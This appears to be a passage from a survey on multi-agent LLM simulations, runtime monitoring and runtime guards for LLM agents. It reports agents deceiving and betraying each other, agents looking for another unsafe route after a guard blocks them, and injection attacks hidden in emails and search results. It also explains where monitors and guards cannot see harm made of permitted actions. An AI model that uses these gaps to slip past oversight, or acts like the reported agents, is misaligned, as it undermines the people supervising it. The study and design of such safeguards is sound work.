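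Removing benevolence from every agent quickly made the population collapse. When the researchers removed it from only some agents, the outcome worsened abruptly once around 25% lacked it. They estimated that the normal community could lose about 19 agents before it tended to keep shrinking, compared with about 5 for the community without benevolence. They caution that such thresholds depend on the model, and that resources in CIVA are deliberately scarce, so cooperation matters more than it might elsewhere.

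Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the average population over a run, divided by the starting population. This is easy to compute, but a community can collapse and still score well. A community that stays at twice its starting size for the first half of a run and is extinct for the second half scores 1, the same as a community whose size never changes. They therefore also plot the population over time.

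Zhang and colleagues report that agents told to value power deceived and betrayed each other more often. GPT-5 identified these behaviours from the logs, and they warn that it may share biases with the agents it was judging. In the mixed Emergence World town, an audit confirmed fewer than half of a classifier's deception flags, which is a reason to treat CIVA's deception figures as rough.

### Newer models and new ways to fail

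Recent GovSim results look much better than those of 2024, but studies do not always measure survival the same way. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the game with Qwen3.5-35B and did not let the agents talk. The resource lasted 26.5% of the twelve rounds on average, and 85.2% when the prompt asked each agent to work out a division of the resource from the shared situation and take only the part that matched its role. Both figures are shares of rounds, while Piatti and colleagues' survival rate is a share of runs. By their measure, GPT-4o's survival rate in 2024 was 53%, although its runs lasted 9.3 months on average, or 78% of the maximum.

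*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted GovSim for four agents who share a pool of money that doubles each round up to a cap of $120. Some newer models never let the pool collapse when all the agents were equals, including GPT-5, which sustained it in all five runs. GPT-5 also succeeded every time when one agent, the "boss", chose after seeing what the others had taken but had the same limit of $30 per round as everyone else. It failed every time when the last agent was a "king" who could take everything that was left. GPT-4o, an older model, survived all five runs even with a king, so removing the last agent's limit makes collapse possible but not certain.

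Success among copies of one model may not carry over to mixed groups either. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game where six players must together pay 120 units into a pool over ten rounds. If they fall short, they may all lose their remaining savings. Each player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, so six players who always pay 2 reach exactly 120. If one of them pays nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses the target. This happened often in mixed groups where one model stopped paying at the end and the others paid exactly their share. Groups that had overpaid could still reach the target. "The pool reaches 120 by round ten" is a simple run property, but we cannot tell from testing each model among its own copies whether a mixed group will satisfy it.

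Even groups of identical agents can overuse a scarce resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed it. When demand was 20% above the fastest possible refill, all three drained it below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users could have sustained the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. No single request for energy was harmful, so a rule about single requests would have to account for the reserve's level and the other agents' requests.

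The most elaborate recent version of GovSim lets agents write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports 40 runs per condition with eight models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. When fish were plentiful, communities survived "intact" in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, communities survived intact in 2.5% of runs, even with laws.

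"Intact" here means that the run lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the community exiled some of its members. The same intact rate can therefore reflect different outcomes. When the lake was too small, two different changes each raised the rate from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). One let the models reason at greater length, and all eleven intact communities survived by removing members. The other gave the community a stocked treasury, and ten of the eleven kept all five agents. As printed, the formula for "intact" does not require anyone to remain, so a community that exiled everyone would satisfy it if the simulation reached the twelfth round.

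## What can be decided by watching a system run?

The researchers who counted crimes and collapses in these worlds worked from finished runs. This is the easy case, because any precise question about what a complete log records can be answered from the log. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the finished history of a group of LLM agents for clashes over shared data, such as an agent reading the same item twice and getting two different values. Each clash is a fact about a finite history, so the researchers could prove that the monitor finds every clash of the specified kinds and raises no false alarms, a proof that most monitors in use lack.

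People operating a town while it runs have only the beginning of its log, which could continue in many ways. Runtime verification is the study of what they can conclude from that beginning.

### From formula to monitor

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives an exact rule for the three verdicts of a runtime monitor. After reading a finite beginning of a run, the monitor reports "violated" if no continuation satisfies the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. A monitor that follows this rule reports "violated" or "satisfied" as early as possible. But there are infinitely many continuations, so a program cannot try them one by one.

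Automata make the rule computable. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, sets out the construction, which has four steps:

1. Build two automata from the formula. The "satisfying" automaton accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy the formula, and the "violating" automaton accepts exactly the runs that violate it.
2. In each automaton, remove every state from which no accepted run is possible.
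3. Make each automaton deterministic, so that every finite beginning leads to one definite position. The usual method treats each set of states that the automaton could be in as a single state.
4. Run both automata side by side on the log. If both can still continue, the verdict is "undecided". If the satisfying automaton is stuck, the verdict is "violated", and if the violating automaton is stuck, it is "satisfied".

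The formula ¬fish₃ U licence₃ requires that agent 3 get a licence and not fish before then. While the agent has no licence and does not fish, both automata can continue. If the licence arrives, the violating automaton has no move left, and the monitor reports "satisfied". If the agent fishes without a licence, the satisfying automaton has no move left, and the monitor reports "violated".

The second step matters when a specification's requirements conflict. Suppose a town's rules require a thief to eventually pay a fine, but also forbid a thief from ever transferring money again. After the first theft, no continuation can satisfy both rules. A monitor with the second step reports the violation at the theft, while one without it could wait forever for the fine.

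In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but practical formulas usually produce much smaller monitors. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a standard collection of real-world specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

Watching a run is easier than model checking because the monitor handles one run instead of all of them, but it supports fewer conclusions. If a finite model returns to an earlier state, an analyst can infer that the same loop could repeat forever. Someone who sees from the log that the lake has returned to 100 tonnes can't infer this, because the log may omit part of the state, such as what the agents remember about each other.

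In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) built a monitor of this kind for a multi-agent system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One component captures every message between agents and sends it to a separate program, which checks the sequence against a formal protocol. One rule in the protocol is that the human user should not change the subject before the agents have finished the current task. If the user does, the program reports a violation, and a designated agent can warn the others.

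The order of events in a log can also be meaningless. In the toy fishery, all harvests happen at once, but a log has to list them in some order, and the formula "agent 2 never fishes directly after agent 1" could pass or fail depending on the order the software used. Leucker solves this with a temporal logic in which every formula has the same truth value for all orderings of independent actions. The monitor then gives the same verdict for each ordering, although it can be vastly larger than a monitor for an ordinary LTL formula.

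### Testing four properties

A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a finite beginning of a run good if it guarantees that the property holds, bad if it guarantees that the property fails, and ugly if no further observation could settle the matter. The monitorable properties are exactly those with no ugly beginnings.

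"No theft ever" is monitorable, since any theft-free beginning can continue with a theft. Bollig proves that every safety property is monitorable. If every continuation of a beginning satisfies the property, the beginning is already good. Otherwise, some continuation violates it, and a violation of a safety property always shows up after finitely many steps.

"At most three thefts in any 24 hours" is also a safety property, but its monitor needs a clock. The monitor can store the times of the last three thefts and report a violation if another occurs within 24 hours of the oldest. Formulas about time can be much harder to monitor when they refer to the time until a future event. According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), nobody had studied monitorability for timed properties until 2025.

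"Every debt is eventually repaid", or G (debt → F repaid), is not monitorable. After any finite beginning, the agents could repay everything they owe and never borrow again, which would satisfy the property, or take out one more loan and never repay it, which would violate it. So every beginning is ugly, and the monitor reports "undecided" forever. This happens because the property combines "eventually" with an unlimited number of future debts. "Agent 3 eventually repays Monday's loan" is monitorable, because it covers a single debt and a repayment on any later day settles it. A deadline for each repayment would make the original property monitorable too.

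"The long-run theft rate is at most one a day" is also not monitorable, because later events can outweigh any finite beginning in a long-run average.

| Property | Verdicts the monitor can reach | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft ever | Violated, undecided | Yes |
| At most three thefts in any 24 hours | Violated, undecided | Yes |
| Every debt is eventually repaid | Undecided only | No |
| The long-run theft rate is at most one a day | Undecided only | No |

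If a property is monitorable, a verdict always remains possible, but the monitor may never reach one. In a town where no theft occurs, for example, the monitor for "no theft ever" never reaches a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç note in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) that a verdict is certain on every run only for properties whose violations and satisfactions both show up after finitely many steps, such as "no theft in the first thirty days".

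Some properties that are not safety properties can also be monitored, although Bauer and colleagues describe the contrary belief as popular. "Either a police station eventually opens or no theft ever occurs" is not a safety property, because a station could still open after a theft. It is monitorable because the opening of a station would settle it. An algorithm can decide whether an LTL formula is monitorable, so a designer can find out before the town starts.

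### What the monitor knows and sees

All these results assume that any sequence of events can come next. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that a model of the system can change whether a property is monitorable, because it rules out some continuations. In the toy fishery, "the lake is full again and again", or G F (stock = 100), is not monitorable if every continuation is allowed. But under the fishery's equation, an empty lake stays empty. A monitor that uses the equation can therefore report a violation in the month when the lake empties. Since the agents could empty it in any month, the property becomes monitorable.

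The same reasoning applies to the long-run theft rate. Suppose the town's software guarantees that dead agents never return and that nobody new can join. Once everyone is dead, the long-run rate must be zero, so a monitor that uses this guarantee can correctly report "satisfied", which is another case of satisfaction by extinction.

Missing information can reduce what an observer is able to decide. Bollig discusses faults that the observer cannot see directly and must infer from their effects. If a town's log omits thefts but records every balance and every legitimate payment, an unexplained loss reveals a theft. If the log records only conversations, a run with a theft may look the same as a run without one, so even "no theft ever" can stay undecided after a theft has happened.

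### Estimates instead of verdicts

A monitor that outputs "undecided" about the theft rate for ten years is correct but not very useful. Henzinger and Saraç therefore study monitors that output a number after each event and revise it as the run continues. One of their examples is the longest time a server takes to answer a request. The same method works for debts if the town allows only one at a time. One counter holds the age of the current debt, and another holds the greatest age so far, which is the monitor's output. The output never decreases, and it approaches the true maximum for the whole run. If an agent never repays a debt, the number keeps rising, which gives the operator a warning that monitoring the formula G (debt → F repaid) could not.

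Computing an average takes three counters and a division, and the estimate can rise or fall. In both cases, the estimates are guaranteed to approach the right value only if the run continues forever, and the operator cannot tell how close the current estimate is.

Better precision can require more memory. Henzinger and Saraç's result implies that a monitor needs four counters to keep exact records for two kinds of debt, say money and energy. A monitor with three can follow the money debt whenever both are outstanding, but it will sometimes underestimate the record for energy. The extra memory hardly matters for ten agents, but in a town of 1,000, keeping two counters for each possible pair of borrower and lender would take about two million counters.

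Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019) found that some questions about frequencies need far less memory if an approximate answer is enough. One such question is which event is most common in a run. Keeping an exact, up-to-date answer takes one counter for each kind of event, which in Emergence World would mean more than 120 for the tools alone. Their method uses four counters. It compares how often the current candidate and a randomly chosen alternative occur over, say, the next ten events. The more frequent of the two becomes the candidate and is compared with a new alternative over the next eleven events, and each later round is one event longer. Two counters record how often the two events occur, and the other two track the length of the round.

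The favourite eventually settles on the right answer with probability one if the system is a connected Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, and "connected" means that every state can be reached from every other. Emergence World does not meet this condition if the state includes who is alive, because a town with three living agents can never return to having ten. The method also assumes a fixed list of events, but agents in Emergence World can add tools by vote.

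### Confidence intervals

An operator deciding today whether to stop the town needs to know how far off an estimate might be. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that give an interval and a confidence level after every event. Their examples concern fairness, and in one the monitor watches a bank's lending decisions and estimates the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan. Each update took less than a millisecond, and the intervals narrow as the run gets longer.

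The underlying mathematics is simplest for coin tosses, which Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use as a model for all such problems. Suppose that each day has the same probability of containing a theft, independently of all other days. After t days, the monitor takes the share of days with a theft and adds and subtracts

error = √( ln(2/δ) / 2t )

where δ is the accepted probability of being wrong. This is Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality in statistics. With δ = 0.05 and 30 theft days out of 100, the error is about 0.14, so the monitor reports a probability between 16% and 44%.

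This interval is pointwise sound, meaning that on any one day fixed in advance, it contains the true value with probability at least 95%. But an operator who checks it every day has a new chance of being misled each time. Cano and colleagues note that over an infinite run, a pointwise sound monitor will almost surely be wrong at least once. A monitor is uniformly sound if, with probability at least 95%, every interval it gives during the run contains the true value. An operator who plans to shut the town down the first time the interval lies above a limit needs uniform soundness.

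Uniform soundness gives less precise estimates than pointwise soundness. By Cano and colleagues' formula, the error after 100 days is about 0.28, compared with 0.14 for the pointwise version. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 3,700 days instead of 738.

Both guarantees depend on how the process evolves. Cano and colleagues give an example with two coins, which we can adapt to a town with good and bad spells. Thefts occur on 90% of days in a bad spell and 10% of days in a good one, and each day there is a 0.1% chance of switching between the two. In the long run, half of all days have a theft. But after 200 days of a bad spell, the coin-toss monitor would report with high confidence that the probability of a theft is between about 80% and 100%. This range misses the long-run rate because the days are not independent.

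A more cautious monitor can handle such spells if someone supplies the process's mixing time, roughly how long its starting point continues to affect its behavior. For this town the mixing time is about 350 days. By the bound Cano and colleagues give for this case, narrowing the error to 0.05 would take more than two million days of observation.

The monitor also cannot work out the mixing time without further assumptions. Cano and colleagues prove that if the process may evolve in any way, the only estimate a monitor can give of a long-run average is that it lies between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a coin that lands tails on every toss up to some toss k and heads on every toss afterwards. An observer who has seen only tails cannot tell whether the switch to heads is still to come or will never happen.

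In an open-ended environment, the system's behavior can change while it is being monitored. For example, a town may be peaceful for eight days, and on the ninth its agents may approve a tool that makes stealing easy. The first eight days may show no sign of this, and a mixing time estimated from them would no longer apply. Perhaps the monitor could start again after each new tool, but then it would rarely have enough data for a narrow interval.

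Only claims about the future or about underlying probabilities require these assumptions. In any environment, a monitor can calculate the exact share of days so far that had a theft.

### What several runs add

In *The complexity of being monitorable*, Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) remark that a monitor's verdict is valid only for the executions it has observed. An operator who can restart the town can observe more executions, and can then refute some claims that no single run could refute.

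Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study such claims about what a system can do. One example is "if agent 3 can vote at the start, it cannot also steal at the start". Neither a run that begins with a vote nor a run that begins with a theft disproves this alone, but the two together do if they started from the same state. The paper shows how to calculate, from the form of such a property, how many runs it takes to find a violation.

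Restarting a system and watching it again does not always show whether it breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that after a conversation, an agent that can vote must not also be able to steal. If the agent talks and then votes in one run, and talks and then steals in another, the two runs may not refute the rule. The conversations could have looked the same in the log but left the agent in different states, one where it could only vote and one where it could only steal. The runs do refute the rule if the conversation always leads to the same state. A designer may know this about some actions but not others.

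Several runs can also provide the independence that days within one run lack. If an operator starts every town from the same state with fresh random numbers and lets no information pass between them, the outcomes are like tosses of a single coin, however strangely each town behaves. Statistical model checking relies on this. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes how the analyst simulates the system for finitely many runs and tests statistically whether the results support the specification. The method requires only a simulator and a way to evaluate each run, not a description of how the system works inside.

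### How many towns would it take?

Suppose an operator wants to know the probability that a town like those in Emergence World collapses within 15 days, meaning that fewer than five of its ten agents are alive at some point. A program can check this for each finished run. To estimate the probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8

so 738 runs are enough. One after another, at 15 days each, they would take 11,070 days, or about 30 years. If the operator ran 100 towns at a time, they would take four months. At the rate of the five published runs of Emergence World, 738 runs would contain about ten million actions.

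The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the error, and an error of 0.01 would require 18,445 runs. The version of GovSim in which agents write laws had 40 runs per condition, which gives an error of 0.21 by the same formula.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds whatever the true probability is. If collapse is rare, other calculations need fewer runs. For example, 299 runs without a collapse are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%.

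Software can also set the number of runs as the results come in. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) applies the tool MultiVeStA to a model of economic growth. The user specifies the width of the confidence interval and the confidence level, and the tool runs only as many simulations as it needs to reach them.

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, used the same tool on a simulation that included an LLM. The simulation was a version of Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One agent asked a language model which of its neighbours were similar, and the other 320 or so followed the usual fixed rule. The researchers estimated the share of agents content with their location at each of 60 steps, with a 95% interval no wider than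 0.1. That is the same precision as in the collapse example, but 20 runs were enough because the share hardly varied from run to run. A yes-or-no outcome such as collapse varies much more unless it is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Those 20 runs took 8,917 seconds with the language model and about 2 seconds without it. If all the agents had used the model, with one call at a time, the experiment would have taken about a month. Blando and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, but this is weak evidence that LLM agents can safely replace simple rules. Only one of the 320 agents used the model, so even if it were always discontented, the average would barely change unless its moves also upset many others.

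### What the 738 runs certify

The result of such an experiment applies only to the software, language models, prompts and starting state used in the simulation, and only over 15 days. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the experiment. This is another reason not to spread the runs over 30 years, since the same models would no longer be available by the end. If the real town differs from the simulated one, for instance because people can join it, the error of 0.05 does not include the effect of that difference.

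For an open-ended environment, the method has one advantage over monitoring a single run. The operator doesn't have to list the tools agents might invent, because the agents in each simulated town can invent their own and collapse is defined only by how many agents are alive. The estimate therefore includes the effects of inventions that arise within the 15 days, in proportion to how often they arise.

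Rare inventions are still easy to miss. If one town in 1,000 invents a tool that destroys it, there is a 48% chance that none of the 738 simulated towns will invent one.

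## What do runtime guards on AI agents enforce?

Running a town 738 times shows roughly how often such towns collapse, but to prevent a particular town from collapsing, the operator needs enforcement. LLM agents act through tool calls, which the model writes as structured text and separate software carries out. A runtime guard is a program that runs between the model and that software. It checks each proposed call and the history of the run against its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or replaces it.

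### What blocking can guarantee

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) builds on Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a guard can enforce safety properties by halting a run at the first forbidden action. Halting cannot enforce anything else, because the guard must act without information about the rest of the run. For any other property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still have led to compliance. Letting this run continue forever permits a violation, but halting it may stop an agent that was about to comply.

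When a guard cannot enforce a property, a designer can sometimes have it enforce a stricter one. For example, a guard cannot enforce a long-run average of at most 5 crimes a day, but it can enforce a cap of 5 in any 24 hours by blocking the sixth crime. But the cap also rules out some runs whose long-run average would have been acceptable.

The guard must also be able to stop the event that causes the violation. "Every complaint gets a hearing within thirty days" is a safety property, but the passage of time violates it, and no guard can block that. The condition that at least five agents stay alive has the same problem in Emergence World, where an agent can die by doing nothing until its energy runs out.

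A guard can enforce some collective outcomes. Suppose a guard in the toy fishery processes the month's catches one at a time and rejects any that would bring the total above the sustainability threshold of half the stock. The stock then never falls, however many agents join. The guard still only accepts or rejects single catches, but it needs a running total for all the agents. It also does not ensure fairness, since agents late in the queue may get no fish.

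### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a guard called Agent-C for rules about the order of actions. One of their examples is a shop's customer service agent, which must identify a customer before opening an order. The rule uses an operator called Before, which Agent-C translates into first-order logic. With ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is", the translation is roughly

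∀t (open_orderₜ → ∃t′ < t (identifyₜ′ and the identified customer owns the order))

So the agent must identify an order's owner before opening that order. The other operators are After (a second call must follow the first), Seq (two calls must both occur, in a given order), Forall (every call to a tool must meet a condition) and Exists (at least one call must).

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to data the tools currently hold. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but the history of calls may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks up the payment record through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies.

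When the model proposes a call, the guard works as follows:

1. It adds the proposed call to the history.
2. It asks Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true together, whether any continuation of this history satisfies all the rules.
3. If Z3 finds that one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the guard discards the call and the model generates another.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the guard substitutes a harmless call that records an error.

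A runtime monitor uses the same test to reach the verdict "violated", but the guard applies it before the action instead of after it. Formulas about order numbers and amounts can be much harder to decide than LTL, so Kamath and colleagues limited the solver Z3 to two minutes. The guard accepts a call only if Z3 returns a positive answer, so it may block an acceptable call when Z3 runs out of time.

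Agent-C can also intervene while the model is still writing. If it has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, it can return to the start of a faulty call and have the model continue differently from there. Providers of closed models do not expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to those models. Agent-C enforces the rules either way, but in tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, returning to the start of the call took up to 40% fewer input tokens than resending the prompt.

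Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the history still complies after that call. They also prove that every session that ends normally has satisfied all the rules. A session that does not end normally can still violate a rule that uses After. For example, if every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it. If the agent then stops without closing the file, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. This detects the violation but does not prevent it.

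The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. This is reasonable for one agent serving one customer, but less so for ten agents sharing a database.

The researchers tested the runtime guard Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM plays the customer of a shop or an airline. They used 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 in which a dishonest customer wants something forbidden. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks, but in 24% of the shop tasks with a dishonest customer. With Agent-C, all five models tested followed the rules every time.

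The theorem predicts the perfect compliance score, so the effect on useful work is more informative. The share of ordinary tasks that Sonnet completed correctly and within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for the shop. For the airline, it went from 42.0% to 43.5%, which may be noise, and more than half of the tasks still failed despite perfect compliance.

### Three other kinds of rule

Other guards differ in what their rules can express. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language of short rules that respond to events. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) predicts violations from past runs. ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) uses contracts written in a version of LTL for finite runs.

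| System | What a rule can refer to | What happens when a rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event, and any test that a programmer writes in code | Stop, ask the user, run a fixed action or ask the model to reconsider |
| Agent-C | The order of calls, their contents and the tools' current data | The model generates a different call |
| ContrAgent | The order and number of calls, and conditions on the environment | Block the call, redirect it or ask a person |
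| ProbGuard | The probability of reaching an unsafe state | Add a warning to the prompt, or halt |

A typical AgentSpec rule requires the user to confirm a money transfer before it happens if the recipient is not a family member. The language has no "before" or "until" operator to link two actions, so a rule about history has to use ordinary code inside its test. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the rule's response. "Stop" blocks the action, whereas asking the model to reconsider relies on the model's judgment.

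Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. It stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but they had written its rules from descriptions of the same risks. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When Kamath and colleagues wrote τ-bench's policies as AgentSpec rules, the model Qwen3-32B followed the policies in 84% of ordinary shop tasks and 79% of ordinary airline tasks. It completed 38.7% of airline tasks within the rules with AgentSpec, compared with 35.8% with Agent-C.

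A ContrAgent contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep every refund within the authorised limit. Contracts can also restrict the number of times an action occurs, as in "at most two transfers", or require a particular next action.

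Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer service tasks in seven fields, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the guard, the agent completed 90% of permitted tasks, compared with 91% without it, and correctly refused 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32%. With the rules in the prompt instead, the agent correctly refused 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. When they used a weaker model, the refusal rate fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with the guard.

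ContrAgent handles open-ended duties much like Agent-C does. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, the contract stays pending until the session ends. The software then reminds the agent and records a failure if no confirmation follows.

The two systems can still reach different decisions, because ContrAgent checks each contract separately while Agent-C checks all its rules together. In the earlier town example, a thief must eventually pay a fine but may never transfer money again. If these rules were separate contracts, ContrAgent would allow the theft, block the payment, and report an unpaid fine at the end. Its advance check for conflicts would not catch the problem, because a run without thefts satisfies both contracts. Agent-C would block the theft, because nothing that happened after it could satisfy both rules.

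ProbGuard is the only one of the four that uses probabilities. It describes each moment by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From past runs, it estimates how often one combination of facts follows another, which gives a Markov chain. During a new run, it uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe combination. In one example, an agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and ProbGuard intervenes because this probability is 0.86, below the required minimum of 0.9.

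In the version for LLM agents that Wang and Wei describe in most detail, the guard adds a warning to the prompt. The agent may ignore the warning, so the guard monitors and advises but does not enforce. In household tasks, the warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter setting that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning.

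In additional tests on driving software that does not use an LLM, ProbGuard's average warning time before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios at the most permissive threshold. ProbGuard learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far fewer than its own theorem requires for a guarantee. It does not update its model during a run, so its estimates could become outdated in an open-ended environment as soon as agents start using a new tool.

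### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring, in which they include blocking, was the most mature way of enforcing rules. They say its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The limit is on future actions, since Agent-C can check a call against everything the agent has already done but cannot predict what the agent will do next.

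The review found almost nothing on runtime guards for several agents together. Of seven systems it compares, including AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard, only one addresses multi-agent safety, and only in part. ContrAgent appeared after the review's main search, but it also supervises one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment.

One study in the review suggests that agents can do very little useful work when a guard blocks their bad actions. It tested two fairly small open-weight models on τ-bench. The guard blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often looked for another unsafe way to reach the same goal. Dantas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models make more mistakes after each refusal because they rarely encounter refusals in training.

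The 5% figure does not hold generally. In Agent-C's experiments, which measured the same thing on the same benchmark, even Qwen3-8B completed about 40% of ordinary tasks correctly and within the rules. The rate may be higher because Agent-C has the model generate a permitted call in place of the forbidden one. But the studies also used different models and guards, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the reason.

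Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade of certainty to the 5% result, Agent-C's perfect compliance and ProbGuard's early warnings. They define that grade to mean that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. A single reviewer selected the studies, and when three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed.

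### A guarantee for several agents

Agent-C assumes that nobody else changes the data. This is a familiar problem in database design, and part of the solution also applies to LLM agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives the example of a travel-booking system. One agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a reservation, while another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the 14th, although neither agent has made a forbidden call.

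The paper calls this "stale generation" and defines it by recorded facts showing that one operation read a value, another then changed it, and the first finished without taking the change into account. It defines three more clashes in the same way: using a tool that has since been withdrawn, relying on another agent's work that is later retracted, and carrying out external actions in the wrong order.

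Each clash is a collective outcome of several agents' actions, but it is easy to specify because the software can log every fact in the definition. A program only has to compare values, times and lists of tools, not decide whether a booking was harmful or what an agent intended. This is why the paper could prove its detectors correct. The proof that they miss nothing assumes that what an agent reads fully determines what it writes. LLM outputs are partly random, so this assumption may not hold, and the detectors may then miss clashes.

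The software prevents stale generation as a guard would, by checking before an operation takes effect whether the data it read are still current. If they are not, the agent has to start again. On one workload this used about 8% more tokens. The alternative, locking the data while an agent is working, multiplied token use by 1.6 to 2.3. The three main systems the paper tested with live agents prevent only stale generation, and one of them does so only if every agent also writes data. A separate system prevented clashes over retracted work in all 120 live sessions in which a retraction occurred.

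Preventing clashes does not ensure a good outcome. Suppose two agents in the toy fishery act in turn instead of simultaneously, and each intends to take half of the stock it sees. If both read 100 tonnes before either fishes, they take 50 each and empty the lake. With the check, the second agent has to read the stock again, so it sees 50 tonnes and takes 25. The remaining 25 tonnes double to 50, so the lake ends the month with half its original stock.

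### Harm made of permitted actions

Whether a guard detects a harmful pattern depends on what its rules cover. Xiao and colleagues list violations in which every call is legitimate on its own, such as a third transfer when the limit is two. A guard can catch these only if it keeps a history of calls instead of checking each one in isolation.

Harm can also occur without a suspicious tool call. In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks that hide instructions in emails and search results. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for instance because the attack affected only the agent's reply.

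With several agents, the harmful pattern may be spread across several histories, and no single guard monitors all of them. If each of the six fishers has its own guard with a limit of 10 tonnes, all six guards correctly allow every catch until the lake is empty. Contracts with assumptions do not necessarily help. Suppose each agent must take at most 10 tonnes, provided that the others together take at most 40. When all six take 10, the others' total is 50 for each agent. Every assumption is false, so all six contracts count as satisfied, and they would still count as satisfied if the agents took more.

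A shared guard with a running total prevents this, but only because its designer knew that the total catch mattered. The two completed vote trades in Emergence World are a harder case. Voting and doing another resident a favour are both permitted there, and an agreement that the agents reached in conversation turned them into a trade.

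## What can temporal logics say about groups of agents?

If each of the six fishers has a guard that limits its catch to 10 tonnes a month, all six guards can work correctly and the lake can still empty. But the limits also allow any one fisher to keep a full lake full, whatever the others do. Without the limits, no fisher could do this alone. If one fisher stops fishing, the other five can take at most 50 tonnes a month. At least 50 tonnes remain, the stock doubles back to 100, and the fisher can do the same next month.

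LTL cannot express claims about what an agent can bring about. Such claims also do not fit the definition of a safety property that Dantas and colleagues use for LLM agents, which is a temporal-logic formula about a single agent's plan. Logicians have developed richer languages for describing what agents know and what groups of agents can do.

### Every run or some run

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs do. The six fishers therefore fail G (left ≥ 50), where "left" is the number of tonnes in the lake after the harvest, because they may all take 10 and leave 40. LTL cannot state that at least one run satisfies a formula. CTL (computation tree logic), a branching-time logic, makes this possible with the symbols ∀, which means "in every run from here", and ∃, which means "in some run from here". The CTL formula ∃G (left ≥ 50) is true when the lake is full, because the six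 could all fish less.

CTL formulas can also nest these symbols. For example, ∀G ∃F (stock = 100) means that, whatever has happened so far, the lake can still become full again. This is false in the toy fishery, since the agents can empty the lake and an empty lake never recovers.

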